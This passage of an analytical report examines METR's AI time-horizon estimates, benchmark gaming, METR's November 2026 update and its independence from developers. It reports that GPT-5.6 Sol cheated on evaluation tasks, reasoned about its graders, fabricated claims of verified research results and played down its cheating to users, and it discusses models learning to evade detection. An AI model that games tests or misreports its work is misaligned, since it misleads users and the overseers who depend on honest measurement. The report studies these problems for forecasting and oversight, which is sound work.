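Excluding the cheating runs probably inflates the model's time horizon. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, removing those runs removes many likely failures. For Sol, it also left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been the most informative about a strong model. When METR moved to version 1.1 of its task suite, it acknowledged that changing the pool of tasks slightly changes the quantity it is estimating. Dropping long tasks for one model also changes that quantity, which makes the model harder to compare with others.

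METR's standard rule makes sense for most purposes, since a customer who wants a working program has little use for one that only passes the checks. OpenAI has a similar rule in one of its own tests, in which models try to improve a smaller AI model and any run that an automated judge classifies as cheating scores zero. But the rule can understate what a model can do. Sol might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating, and finding faults in a test is a skill that could matter for safety.

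### How a few runs can move the horizon

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite have an estimated length of 16 hours or more. At six runs a task, that makes 30 runs out of more than 1,000. Those 30 runs strongly affect where the fitted curve crosses 50% for a model that passes most of the shorter tasks.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A model makes 90 runs on one-hour tasks and passes 80 of them. It also makes six runs on each of two 16-hour tasks. Of these 12 runs, it passes four honestly, fails four honestly and cheats in four. METR's curve can be rewritten as

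$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

where the left side is the ratio of passes to failures, *t* is the task length in hours, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. With only two task lengths, and ignoring METR's task weights, the curve fits both ratios exactly.

On the one-hour tasks the ratio is 80 to 10, so *h* to the power *β* is 8. If cheating counts as failure, the ratio on the 16-hour tasks is 4 to 8, or one half. Dividing the first ratio by the second shows that 16 to the power *β* is 16, so *β* is 1 and the horizon *h* is 8 hours. The same calculation gives the other two rows below.

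| Cheating runs in the example | Passes on 16-hour tasks | *β* | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 4 of 12 | 1 | 8 hours |
| Left out | 4 of 8 | 0.75 | 16 hours |
| As successes | 8 of 12 | 0.5 | 64 hours |

Changing how four of the 102 runs are treated multiplies the horizon by eight. When cheating counts as success, the model passes two-thirds of its runs on the longest tasks, so the curve is still above 50% where the data end. The 64-hour figure comes from extending a shallow curve far past any task in the test. METR's estimate of more than 270 hours for Sol is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its suite reliable.

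With more long tasks, the result would depend much less on how the cheating runs are scored. Suppose the invented suite had twenty 16-hour tasks instead of two, and the model passed 40 of the 120 runs honestly, failed 76 and cheated in the same four. Counting those four as successes would lengthen the horizon only from 8 hours to about 9.

### Earlier OpenAI models

Counting cheating as success increased Sol's horizon more than twentyfold, a much larger effect than for earlier models. It lengthened GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by about 40% in November 2025. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that it more than doubled the horizon of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, from 5.7 hours to 13.

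The GPT-5.4 figures are less certain than the others. Smith's news article is AI-generated and reports preliminary results, and the update log on METR's public page gives neither figure. Smith treats the 13-hour result as a failure of the benchmark rather than a gain in ability. That is fair, but it doesn't show that 5.7 hours is right, since the model might have passed some of the tasks even without cheating.

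The more capable a model is, the more its horizon depends on the few longest tasks, so the same number of cheating runs can change it much more. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Sol cheated many times as often as GPT-5.4. To separate this effect from a difference in how often the models cheated, a forecaster would need each model's cheating rate at each task length.

### The kind of Goodhart failure

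In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, this is mainly an adversarial failure, with the model as the adversary. Sol interfered with the scoring during the test, so passing a task was no longer good evidence that it could do it. The estimate of more than 270 hours also involves an extremal failure, because it extends the curve to task lengths METR never tested.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained Sol on METR's tasks, most of which are private. A model that had memorised the solutions would have had less need to look for them during the test. Training on other tasks could still have caused the cheating. Reinforcement learning often rewards a model when its work passes an automatic check. If the model passes a faulty check without doing the work, it receives the same reward and may learn to look for such faults elsewhere.

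OpenAI has not confirmed that this happened. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggests that the cheating may reflect "improved instruction following and training intended to increase persistence". OpenAI's own tests give the persistence explanation some support. In simulations of its employees' coding work, Sol misbehaved more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had observed that the problem could be worse when instructions stressed persistence. Better instruction following is a stranger explanation, because METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task forbids.

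OpenAI also looked for "metagaming", its word for a model reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Sol did this somewhat more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests. During Sol's training, metagaming seemed to increase slightly overall, though it varied widely between sets of training data. One might expect this if training taught Sol to pay attention to the checks, but OpenAI did not show that metagaming caused the cheating in METR's test.

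The wording of the tasks may also have contributed. METR cautions that the prompts in its testing software and the instructions for each task can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI says Sol tends to treat actions as permitted unless its instructions clearly prohibit them. A task that asks for the best result without listing the forbidden shortcuts might therefore produce more cheating than one that lists them. METR could test this by running the same tasks with different instructions.

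The test environment also seems to affect how often a model cheats. Sol cheated more than any other model on METR's tasks, but in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, it attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The institute could read Sol's full reasoning but not GPT-5.5's, which should have made Sol's attempts easier to spot. Sol's cheating was particularly pronounced on one task that was impossible to solve.

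OpenAI also reported cases in which Sol cheated on tasks and fabricated research results during internal use. In one, it wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not. Transformer calculates from OpenAI's simulations that about one in 400 coding tasks would involve behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Such behaviour includes deleting data and bypassing security controls, so the figure is not a cheating rate.

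### How OpenAI presented the result

OpenAI reported the problem in the AI self-improvement section of its system card. It said that Sol's detected cheating rate was unusually high, that the measurement depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR did not consider the result robust. It linked to METR's report and added its explanation about persistence.

OpenAI left all three estimates out of the system card. There was good reason to, since METR had disowned the numbers and a reader might have quoted one alone, but readers of the card cannot see that the estimates differed by a factor of more than twenty. OpenAI also omitted METR's statement that Sol's cheating rate was the highest it had detected in any public model tested with that software.

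The omission at least kept OpenAI from using the result as a launch claim, but the company had other numbers to use. R&D World reports that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, slightly above GPT-5.5's 88.0, and 91.9 in a mode that divides the work among several AI agents.

### What forecasters can do with the result

METR had not added Sol to its public page by early September 2026. Testing Sol on the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November would produce a new measurement but could not show which of the June estimates was closest.

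A reliable figure for Sol would have helped show whether progress was still following METR's trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. At METR's post-2023 rate of one doubling every 131 days, the best models would have reached about 25 hours by late June. Counting cheating as failure gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, which would put OpenAI well behind that trend. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours, which would mean progress had accelerated enormously. Sol would rank behind Claude Mythos Preview under the first rule and far ahead of it under the second.

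The choice of rule could also decide whether a forecast looks right. In January, Cotra gave a 60% chance that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be between about 15 and 40 hours. Sol's standard estimate falls below that range, and the other two fall above it. A forecaster could enter Sol as a wide range instead of choosing one estimate or dropping the model. That would keep the evidence that Sol was at least fairly capable without giving a doubtful number much influence over the trend.

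Every published horizon involves similar judgements, although they usually matter less. Language models and keyword searches help METR find suspicious runs, but its reviewers must still judge whether an unusual solution is clever or forbidden. A confidence interval calculated under one scoring rule does not reflect uncertainty about whether that rule is right, so publishing the result under several rules gives forecasters more information.

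METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It looked at other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer, and it also had to approve METR's text.

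METR's conclusion was probably right. Sol's small lead over GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench is consistent with it, although both models score 88%, which leaves little room for a larger lead. Better support came in September, when Sol's general ECI was only two points below Claude Fable 5.1's. But forecasters should not count METR's conclusion as new evidence that the trend continued, because METR used the trend to reach it.

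A future model that cheats less often in METR's tests will not necessarily be easier to measure. METR was reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, but warned that later models that misbehaved much less might have learned to avoid detection. Sol already showed signs of this. In a test that asked for impossibly good results, the UK AI Security Institute found that Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to get past the checks it expected. Sol often played down or left out the cheating when it summarised its work for the user, even though it had called the strategy cheating in its own reasoning.

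METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning, which gave it a better chance of catching such cases. If testers cannot see a model's reasoning, or the model stops writing its plans there, METR may count more cheating runs as honest passes. The model's measured time horizon would then be too long but look ordinary, and METR would have no obvious reason to withhold it.

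## Training on the kinds of task that time horizons measure

OpenAI's suggestion that training for persistence made Sol cheat raises the question of what developers train on. Critics of the time horizon often fail to distinguish three claims: that developers train on METR's own tasks, that they train on similar tasks, and that they want models that can do long software work and would train for it even if METR did not exist. The evidence is weakest for training on METR's own tasks and strongest for an interest in long software work.

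### What developers train on

METR's critics have offered no training record or staff admission showing that a developer deliberately trained on METR's tasks, but they have evidence that models could have seen some answers by accident. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* looked at HCAST, a set of METR tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. HCAST supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in the original suite, and METR acknowledges that about 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the suite. Eleven had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks were public but the solutions were not.

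Witkin concludes that almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks in the suite carry some risk of contamination, meaning that the material may have been in a model's training data. He counted task families, which vary in size, so the share of individual tasks could be quite different. A public question also carries much less risk than a public answer. In March 2026, METR found that leaving out public tasks usually made little difference to a model's time horizon. That is reassuring about those tasks, but the comparison may have missed private tasks whose answers exist elsewhere on the web.

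There is better evidence that developers train on similar tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* says developers have explicitly targeted programming and mathematics. According to *How to game the METR plot*, OpenAI has openly said it targets cybersecurity and machine-learning engineering in its Codex models, and many of METR's tasks come from those two fields. This shows that the subjects overlap, but not that OpenAI chose them because of METR.

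A developer can also buy training tasks. The same essay names Scale, Mercor and Surge as vendors that a developer could hire to produce more tasks like METR's, but it reports no purchase. Even an invoice for a thousand security exercises would be ambiguous evidence that a developer was targeting METR's time horizons, because those exercises would also improve a model that customers use to find security holes. An order that copied METR's task descriptions or its mix of task lengths would be much stronger evidence.

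In an online discussion of METR's graph, someone writing as an employee of a leading developer said that the company cared about long tasks, especially AI research tasks, but not because of METR's benchmark. The employee added that ordinary users choosing between providers neither know nor care about benchmark results. A developer's employee has an obvious interest in saying this, but Rein's account of the suite supports the point about METR's benchmark, since METR chose software tasks partly because developers were already concentrating on them.

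A METR researcher, speaking personally, argued in the same discussion that if developers were competing on time horizons, they would ask METR how to make their models work more independently, and their roadmaps would include dates for reaching 16-hour horizons. The absence of such roadmaps is weak evidence that developers aren't competing on time horizons, because companies rarely publish their training plans.

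A developer that ignores METR can still make the time horizon a worse guide to AI ability in general. If it trains a model hardest on software, the model's time horizon will grow faster than its ability at other work. *How to game the METR plot* makes the same point without accusing developers of training for the graph.

### How much one subject could lift the score

The essay points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite were between one and four hours long, the range of the leading models' horizons during 2025. METR had published a description of every HCAST task, sorted by length. Most of those in that range were machine-learning problems or "capture the flag" security contests, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. The essay argues that a developer could generate practice problems in those two subjects and expect its next model to pass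 a few more of the 14.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. There were only six of those tasks, mostly security contests. The essay's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on security because of the risk of misuse. If so, training it on security could have lengthened its measured horizon.

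A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. A METR employee explained in reply to the essay that the suite's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that they run from *a* to *b* and that a model solves every task shorter than its horizon *h* and none of the longer ones. If it solves a share *s* of all the tasks, then

$$h = a\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{s}$$

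The original tasks ran from about one second to 30 hours, so *b*/*a* is 108,000. One extra success among 170 tasks multiplies the horizon by 108,000 to the power 1/170, or about 1.07. Two extra successes would lengthen it by 15%, and seven, which is half of the 14, would lengthen it by about 60%.

The formula is crude, but it roughly predicts the difference between two models' time horizons. Another participant in the discussion put the overall scores of o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 66% and 75%. Under the formula, that nine-point gap implies that Opus 4.5's horizon is 2.8 times as long as o3's. METR's estimates are 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 94 for o3, a ratio of 3.1. The participant also remarked that sceptics could have described the same progress as a gain of about ten percentage points from a year of enormous investment.

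By this estimate, a developer that trained its model to pass half of the 14 tasks would gain about three months on its rivals at METR's post-2023 rate of progress, which is enough to change a ranking. Such training could not have produced the long-run trend, because passing all 14 tasks would lengthen a horizon only 2.6 times, and horizons grew about sixtyfold from an early version of GPT-4 to GPT-5 on METR's version 1.1 suite. However, the formula understates the influence of a few successes on the longest tasks, which can also change the steepness of METR's curve.

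### METR staff's replies

The essay also argued that METR's choice of curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. Its author had reproduced the trend from each model's overall score alone, using the same steepness for every model. In response, the METR employee fitted a deliberately silly alternative curve and still got exponential growth. Another participant estimated each horizon using only tasks of about the right length, which widened the confidence intervals but left a similar trend. The author then moved towards the view that the curve's shape does not matter.

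They also disagreed about how well human time predicts difficulty for AI. Over the whole suite, task length explained 83% of the variation in models' average success. Without the shortest tasks, which take people a few seconds, it explained 51%. METR staff replied that the percentage falls whenever the range of lengths shrinks. If every task took 47 minutes, length would explain nothing, even if the relationship were real. They had added the very short tasks to widen the range. Their reply answers the statistical complaint, but a forecaster interested in tasks of several hours should still expect length to leave about half of the variation unexplained.

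METR staff accepted the complaint that there were too few tasks. One author of the original paper wrote that the limited number and distribution of tasks was one of the main reasons people read too much into time horizons.

METR's next suite, version 1.1, partly tests the gaming argument. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. If developers had trained narrowly on the old tasks, recent models should have done worse on the new suite. Instead, horizons rose for GPT-5, for o3 (by 29%) and for Claude Opus 4.5 (by 11%). But all the added tasks came from HCAST, whose descriptions were already public, so the result does little to rule out that a developer had trained on every description.

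Opus 4.5 is a better counterexample. It set a record in late 2025 although, according to the essay, it still did poorly on tasks of two to four hours, the range where security contests cluster. Another participant estimated that it was about three months ahead of the trend on tasks of 8 to 16 hours, so its record did not come from the shortcut that the essay describes. The record did depend on a small number of long tasks, which the essay also criticizes. METR later raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but models could soon do tasks so long that even the larger suite had few of them.

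Some participants objected that publicising such a measure would encourage developers to compete on it. The METR researcher who had mentioned roadmaps thought some excitement about it was hard to avoid during an AI boom, and argued that the public had more to learn from the graph than companies, which already believed AI might soon improve itself. METR had tried to discourage a race by not publishing a leaderboard and not colouring the models on the graph by company. It could have published less often or made a worse benchmark, but the researcher found neither option appealing.

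### Automatic scoring and human review

Automatic checks of a model's code usually test whether it produces the right results. People who maintain the code also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR found that AI performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

METR found a similar gap on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software, scored by each project's tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a note showing that maintainers would not accept many of the changes that pass. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short online summary, reports that maintainers rejected half of them because of code quality and broken conventions.

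A rejection rate like that would have a drastic effect on a time horizon. Suppose that reviewers reject a share *r* of the work that passes the automatic checks, whatever the length of the task. The model then produces acceptable work with probability *p*(1 − *r*), and the 50% horizon under human review is

$$h_{\text{review}} = h\,(1 - 2r)^{1/\beta}$$

*How to game the METR plot* used a *β* of 0.7 for all models. At that value, if reviewers rejected 20% of the work that passed automatic checks, a 12-hour horizon would shrink to less than 6 hours. If they rejected half, the model would have no 50% horizon, because even a model that passed every automatic check would produce acceptable work only half the time.

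This does not mean that the true horizons are zero, because SWE-bench tasks differ from METR's, maintainers also reject changes written by people, and some rejected changes need only a few minutes' tidying. A constant rejection rate would leave the doubling time unchanged if *β* stayed the same. The trend would be misleading if the rejection rate changed, for instance because developers put more training into passing tests and the models wrote worse code as a result.

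Evidence from working programmers suggests that longer horizons have brought some practical benefit. METR found in a trial that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers in early 2025, but newer data in its 2026 progress report suggest a material speed-up. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the data show, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. That selection also made the trial unreliable, so METR could not estimate the gain dependably.

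### Are the tasks realistic?

Witkin mainly objects that METR's tasks are too unlike real work to support the conclusions people draw from them. He quotes five differences that Kwa and colleagues had listed themselves: a program can score every task, the model never deals with other people or AI agents, few tasks limit the model's resources, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment doesn't change unless the model changes it. A programmer at work may have to negotiate what to build, stay within a budget, and avoid deleting a customer's data while colleagues change the same code.

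The paper also scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", and no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, since those tasks are the most like real work. It would have been a more cautious headline, but the figure comes from models released up to early 2025 and doesn't show how well current models do. Even METR's messier tasks were scored automatically, so his objection about realism applies to them too.

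When METR tested whether the trend appears outside software, it found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons. The similar growth is evidence against the claim that the trend exists only in METR's suite. But METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so an employer cannot infer from a 12-hour software horizon that a model can do 12 hours, or even 12 minutes, of some other job.

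Witkin also thinks the human times are too long. METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional networks and used about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It paid the testers $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Witkin argues that most testers earned more by working slowly, since only one person could win the speed bonus. Reading the instructions and working out how to submit also added time. In METR's recordings of 50 attempts, these steps often took up between a quarter and three-quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

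These errors would also distort the doubling time if they were proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones. Witkin thinks they probably are, because specialists would save more time on long tasks. Suppose METR measures growth from 5 minutes to 10 hours, or 6.9 doublings, but a specialist would need only 2 hours for the longest task. The true growth over the same period would then be 4.6 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 50% longer.

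ErnestScribbler's reanalysis addresses part of this objection. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, far less than Witkin's account would suggest. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, so some corrections make the models look better. But the reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times for long tasks are too short compared with the rest, and progress has been faster than the graph shows. The bias Witkin describes would have the opposite effect, and METR would have to release more data on its testers to show which is larger.

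### METR's November 2026 update

METR published its largest revision on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on longer and harder tasks than those in version 1.1, and added open-ended work relevant to AI research. On the tasks with checkable answers, the best models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

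The new rate is fast, but it is within the range of METR's earlier estimates, which depended heavily on the starting year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1, with older estimates for models before 2023 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Version 1.1, models from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Version 1.1, models from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | About 110 days | 10 times |

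Joining the 27-hour figure to the older graph could mislead forecasters. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the old suite in February, and nine months of growth at the new rate would have raised the horizon to about 68 hours. Putting 12 and 27 hours on one line would suggest that progress had slowed to one doubling about every eight months. The new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, or the uncertain February estimate may have been too high. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended checking how human time relates to AI difficulty whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks, and this mismatch is a good reason to do so.

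Some of the open-ended tasks had already appeared in METR's safety tests. For its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used a restricted version of a public competition in which entrants train a small language model as quickly as possible. It also tested how well Opus 5.5 could judge conceptual arguments that people had rated.

The models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to a Newsroom America report on an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were improving. METR described the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Designs can apparently meet that bar without being useful to METR's staff.

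Nobody can yet say whether judgement is improving as fast as coding. Time horizons are measured in hours, so METR can calculate how quickly they double, but moving from below a bar to slightly above it gives no comparable rate. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was not surprised by the weaker results, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

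OpenAI found a similar gap internally. Its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons for similar models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' ECI scores, which may account for part of the difference. The internal tasks were also research work, which is much harder for the models than most of METR's older tasks.

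### Why judgement might lag

Training on verifiable tasks would produce this pattern, because reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts. A coding exercise with a one-minute test can supply thousands a day. But it may take six months to find out whether a model chose a good research direction, and even then the result may have depended on luck or on the team that did the work.

A developer can have another AI model judge a research proposal immediately. The model in training may then learn to write proposals that the judge rates highly even if they are poor, an example of Goodhart's law. Coding tests also have faults, but repairing a faulty test is easier than defining good taste in research.

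Epoch AI's study of acceleration fits this explanation. It found acceleration on three measures dominated by programming and mathematics, but none on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools. Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working without tools. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

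The timing gives weaker support. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2025, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought this might produce 8-hour horizons by August. Instead, horizons made no very large jump, though their doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 from ten times a year, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's November rate was still ten times a year, but the slowdown could still come in 2027, or other advances could have offset it.

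The models may also have lacked information that METR's staff had. Designing a useful test for METR requires knowing what METR has already tried, what its current tests miss and what it can afford. A skilled freelancer might fail for the same reason. By contrast, METR's instructions for the coding tasks contain nearly everything a newcomer needs. To tell whether the models lacked knowledge or judgement, METR could give them its internal notes and ask skilled outsiders to design tests with the same information.

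The standards also differ. A 50% horizon requires a model to succeed only half the time and compares it with contractors who are new to a project, while the test designs had to satisfy the specialists who would use them. So some of the gap between coding and judgement would appear even if a model were equally good at both.

Human judges also disagree. If three reviewers score a few dozen test designs, their disagreement can hide a real improvement, whereas METR can run a coding task six times and count the passes. Larger panels of reviewers who do not know whether a person or a model produced the work would show how much of the lag is real. To find out whether training causes it, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with much more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and have such a panel compare the two models' judgement.

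## METR's access to Anthropic and its independence

Some of the best evidence on how fast AI is improving is held by the companies that build it, and METR sees it only on terms those companies accept. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR staff study its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers of the assessment have to rely on METR's judgement far more than readers of a time horizon estimate do, so it matters more who pays METR and who can edit its text.

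### Who controls METR's text

METR's terms varied a good deal during 2026.

| Subject of the assessment | Published | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | Withhold approval of METR's post |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Review and edit text for its own system card |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report | October | Veto the review or redact any part |
| Acceleration of AI research at Anthropic | November | Redact non-public information, but not stop METR disclosing that it had |

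METR tested Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. In a footnote, METR (2026) described an informal understanding that OpenAI would look only for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone after the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

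METR made small cuts to its GPT-5 report in 2025. Sato, who works at METR, listed them online: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI.

METR's agreement for Opus 5.5 was unpaid. For the October review, METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing and its feedback led only to minor changes, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

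Anthropic had its broadest powers in October but did not use them. It used its narrower November powers heavily, probably because METR had seen much more sensitive material by then. The November terms were still better for readers, because the public might never have known about the October review if Anthropic had vetoed it.

### Funding and personal ties

METR relies on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or at their direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In an August 2026 entry in its *Updates*, METR reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

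METR does accept free tokens, which let it use the companies' models without charge. For the November assessment, METR took no payment from Anthropic and used free tokens mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR calls its supply of free tokens "significant" but doesn't give a dollar value. Because these companies sell tokens, free tokens are a form of support even without a cash payment.

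METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. The blogger SE Gyges quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the most detailed attack on METR's independence, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest.

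### What METR examined

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down and to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. He named METR as a suitable evaluator. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had started to receive such access. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October.

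The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, and the assessment took about 28 person-weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and studied data on training, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. It also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic could decline requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. In that respect, METR had less access than an ordinary Anthropic researcher.

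METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### Anthropic's internal index

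The main public evidence is a rise in AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI uses the same statistical method but covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and combines these with Epoch AI's public data. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because few results connect the internal tests with the public ones.

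To detect acceleration, an analyst fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a break in the trend and one after it. If scores rise by *b*₁ points a year before the break and *b*₂ points a year after it, the acceleration is

$$r = \frac{b_2}{b_1}$$

METR put the break at October 2025 and estimated *r* at 1.9, meaning that one year after the break brings as much progress on the index as 1.9 years did before it.

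Shifting the whole scale or stretching it evenly doesn't change the ratio, because both slopes change by the same factor. The mismatch between AECI and Epoch AI's scale is therefore not a problem in itself. Uneven stretching, however, can change the ratio. If ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as five points lower down, scores that rise twice as fast near the top show no acceleration. Nobody can observe the right spacing directly, so METR tried several assumptions about the spread of task difficulty.

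| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

The third row deserves more attention than the confidence interval, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An acceleration of 1.1 would be barely noticeable, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well.

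METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understate its progress at the time. In a hypothetical example, Anthropic's scores rise by 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, so progress appears to speed up by a factor of 1.9. If the true earlier pace was 13.6 points a year, the factor is only 1.4. The other explanation is that Anthropic has tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals have. The rivals' scores could then have exaggerated the earlier pace of progress, which would make 1.4 too low.

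Anthropic could also have started to train harder towards the abilities in its own index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR listed overfitting to benchmarks among the possible reasons its estimate might be too high. Rivals cannot train on Anthropic's private benchmarks, but Anthropic can see them. Outsiders also cannot repeat the calculation, whereas Epoch AI explains its methods publicly. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026), for example, describes a recent change meant to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

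### The cause of the acceleration

METR confidently ruled out one ordinary explanation for the acceleration, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the pace rose to only 1.3 times the old one, the same 80% share would mean that AI added about a quarter of the old pace.

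METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure, and Anthropic's employees disagreed with each other. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Employees also estimated how much AI sped up their own work in informal polls on the company's messaging system, with results as high as twelvefold. METR gave these polls little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run, and METR's earlier trial with programmers had shown that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

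The estimate applies best to tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. METR warned that progress on messier work might not have accelerated as much, and its time horizons have the same limitation.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its conclusions about risk, its analysis of AECI, and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

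One consequence is that METR's conclusion about bottlenecks is nearly impossible to check. METR found no shortage of computing power or data that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

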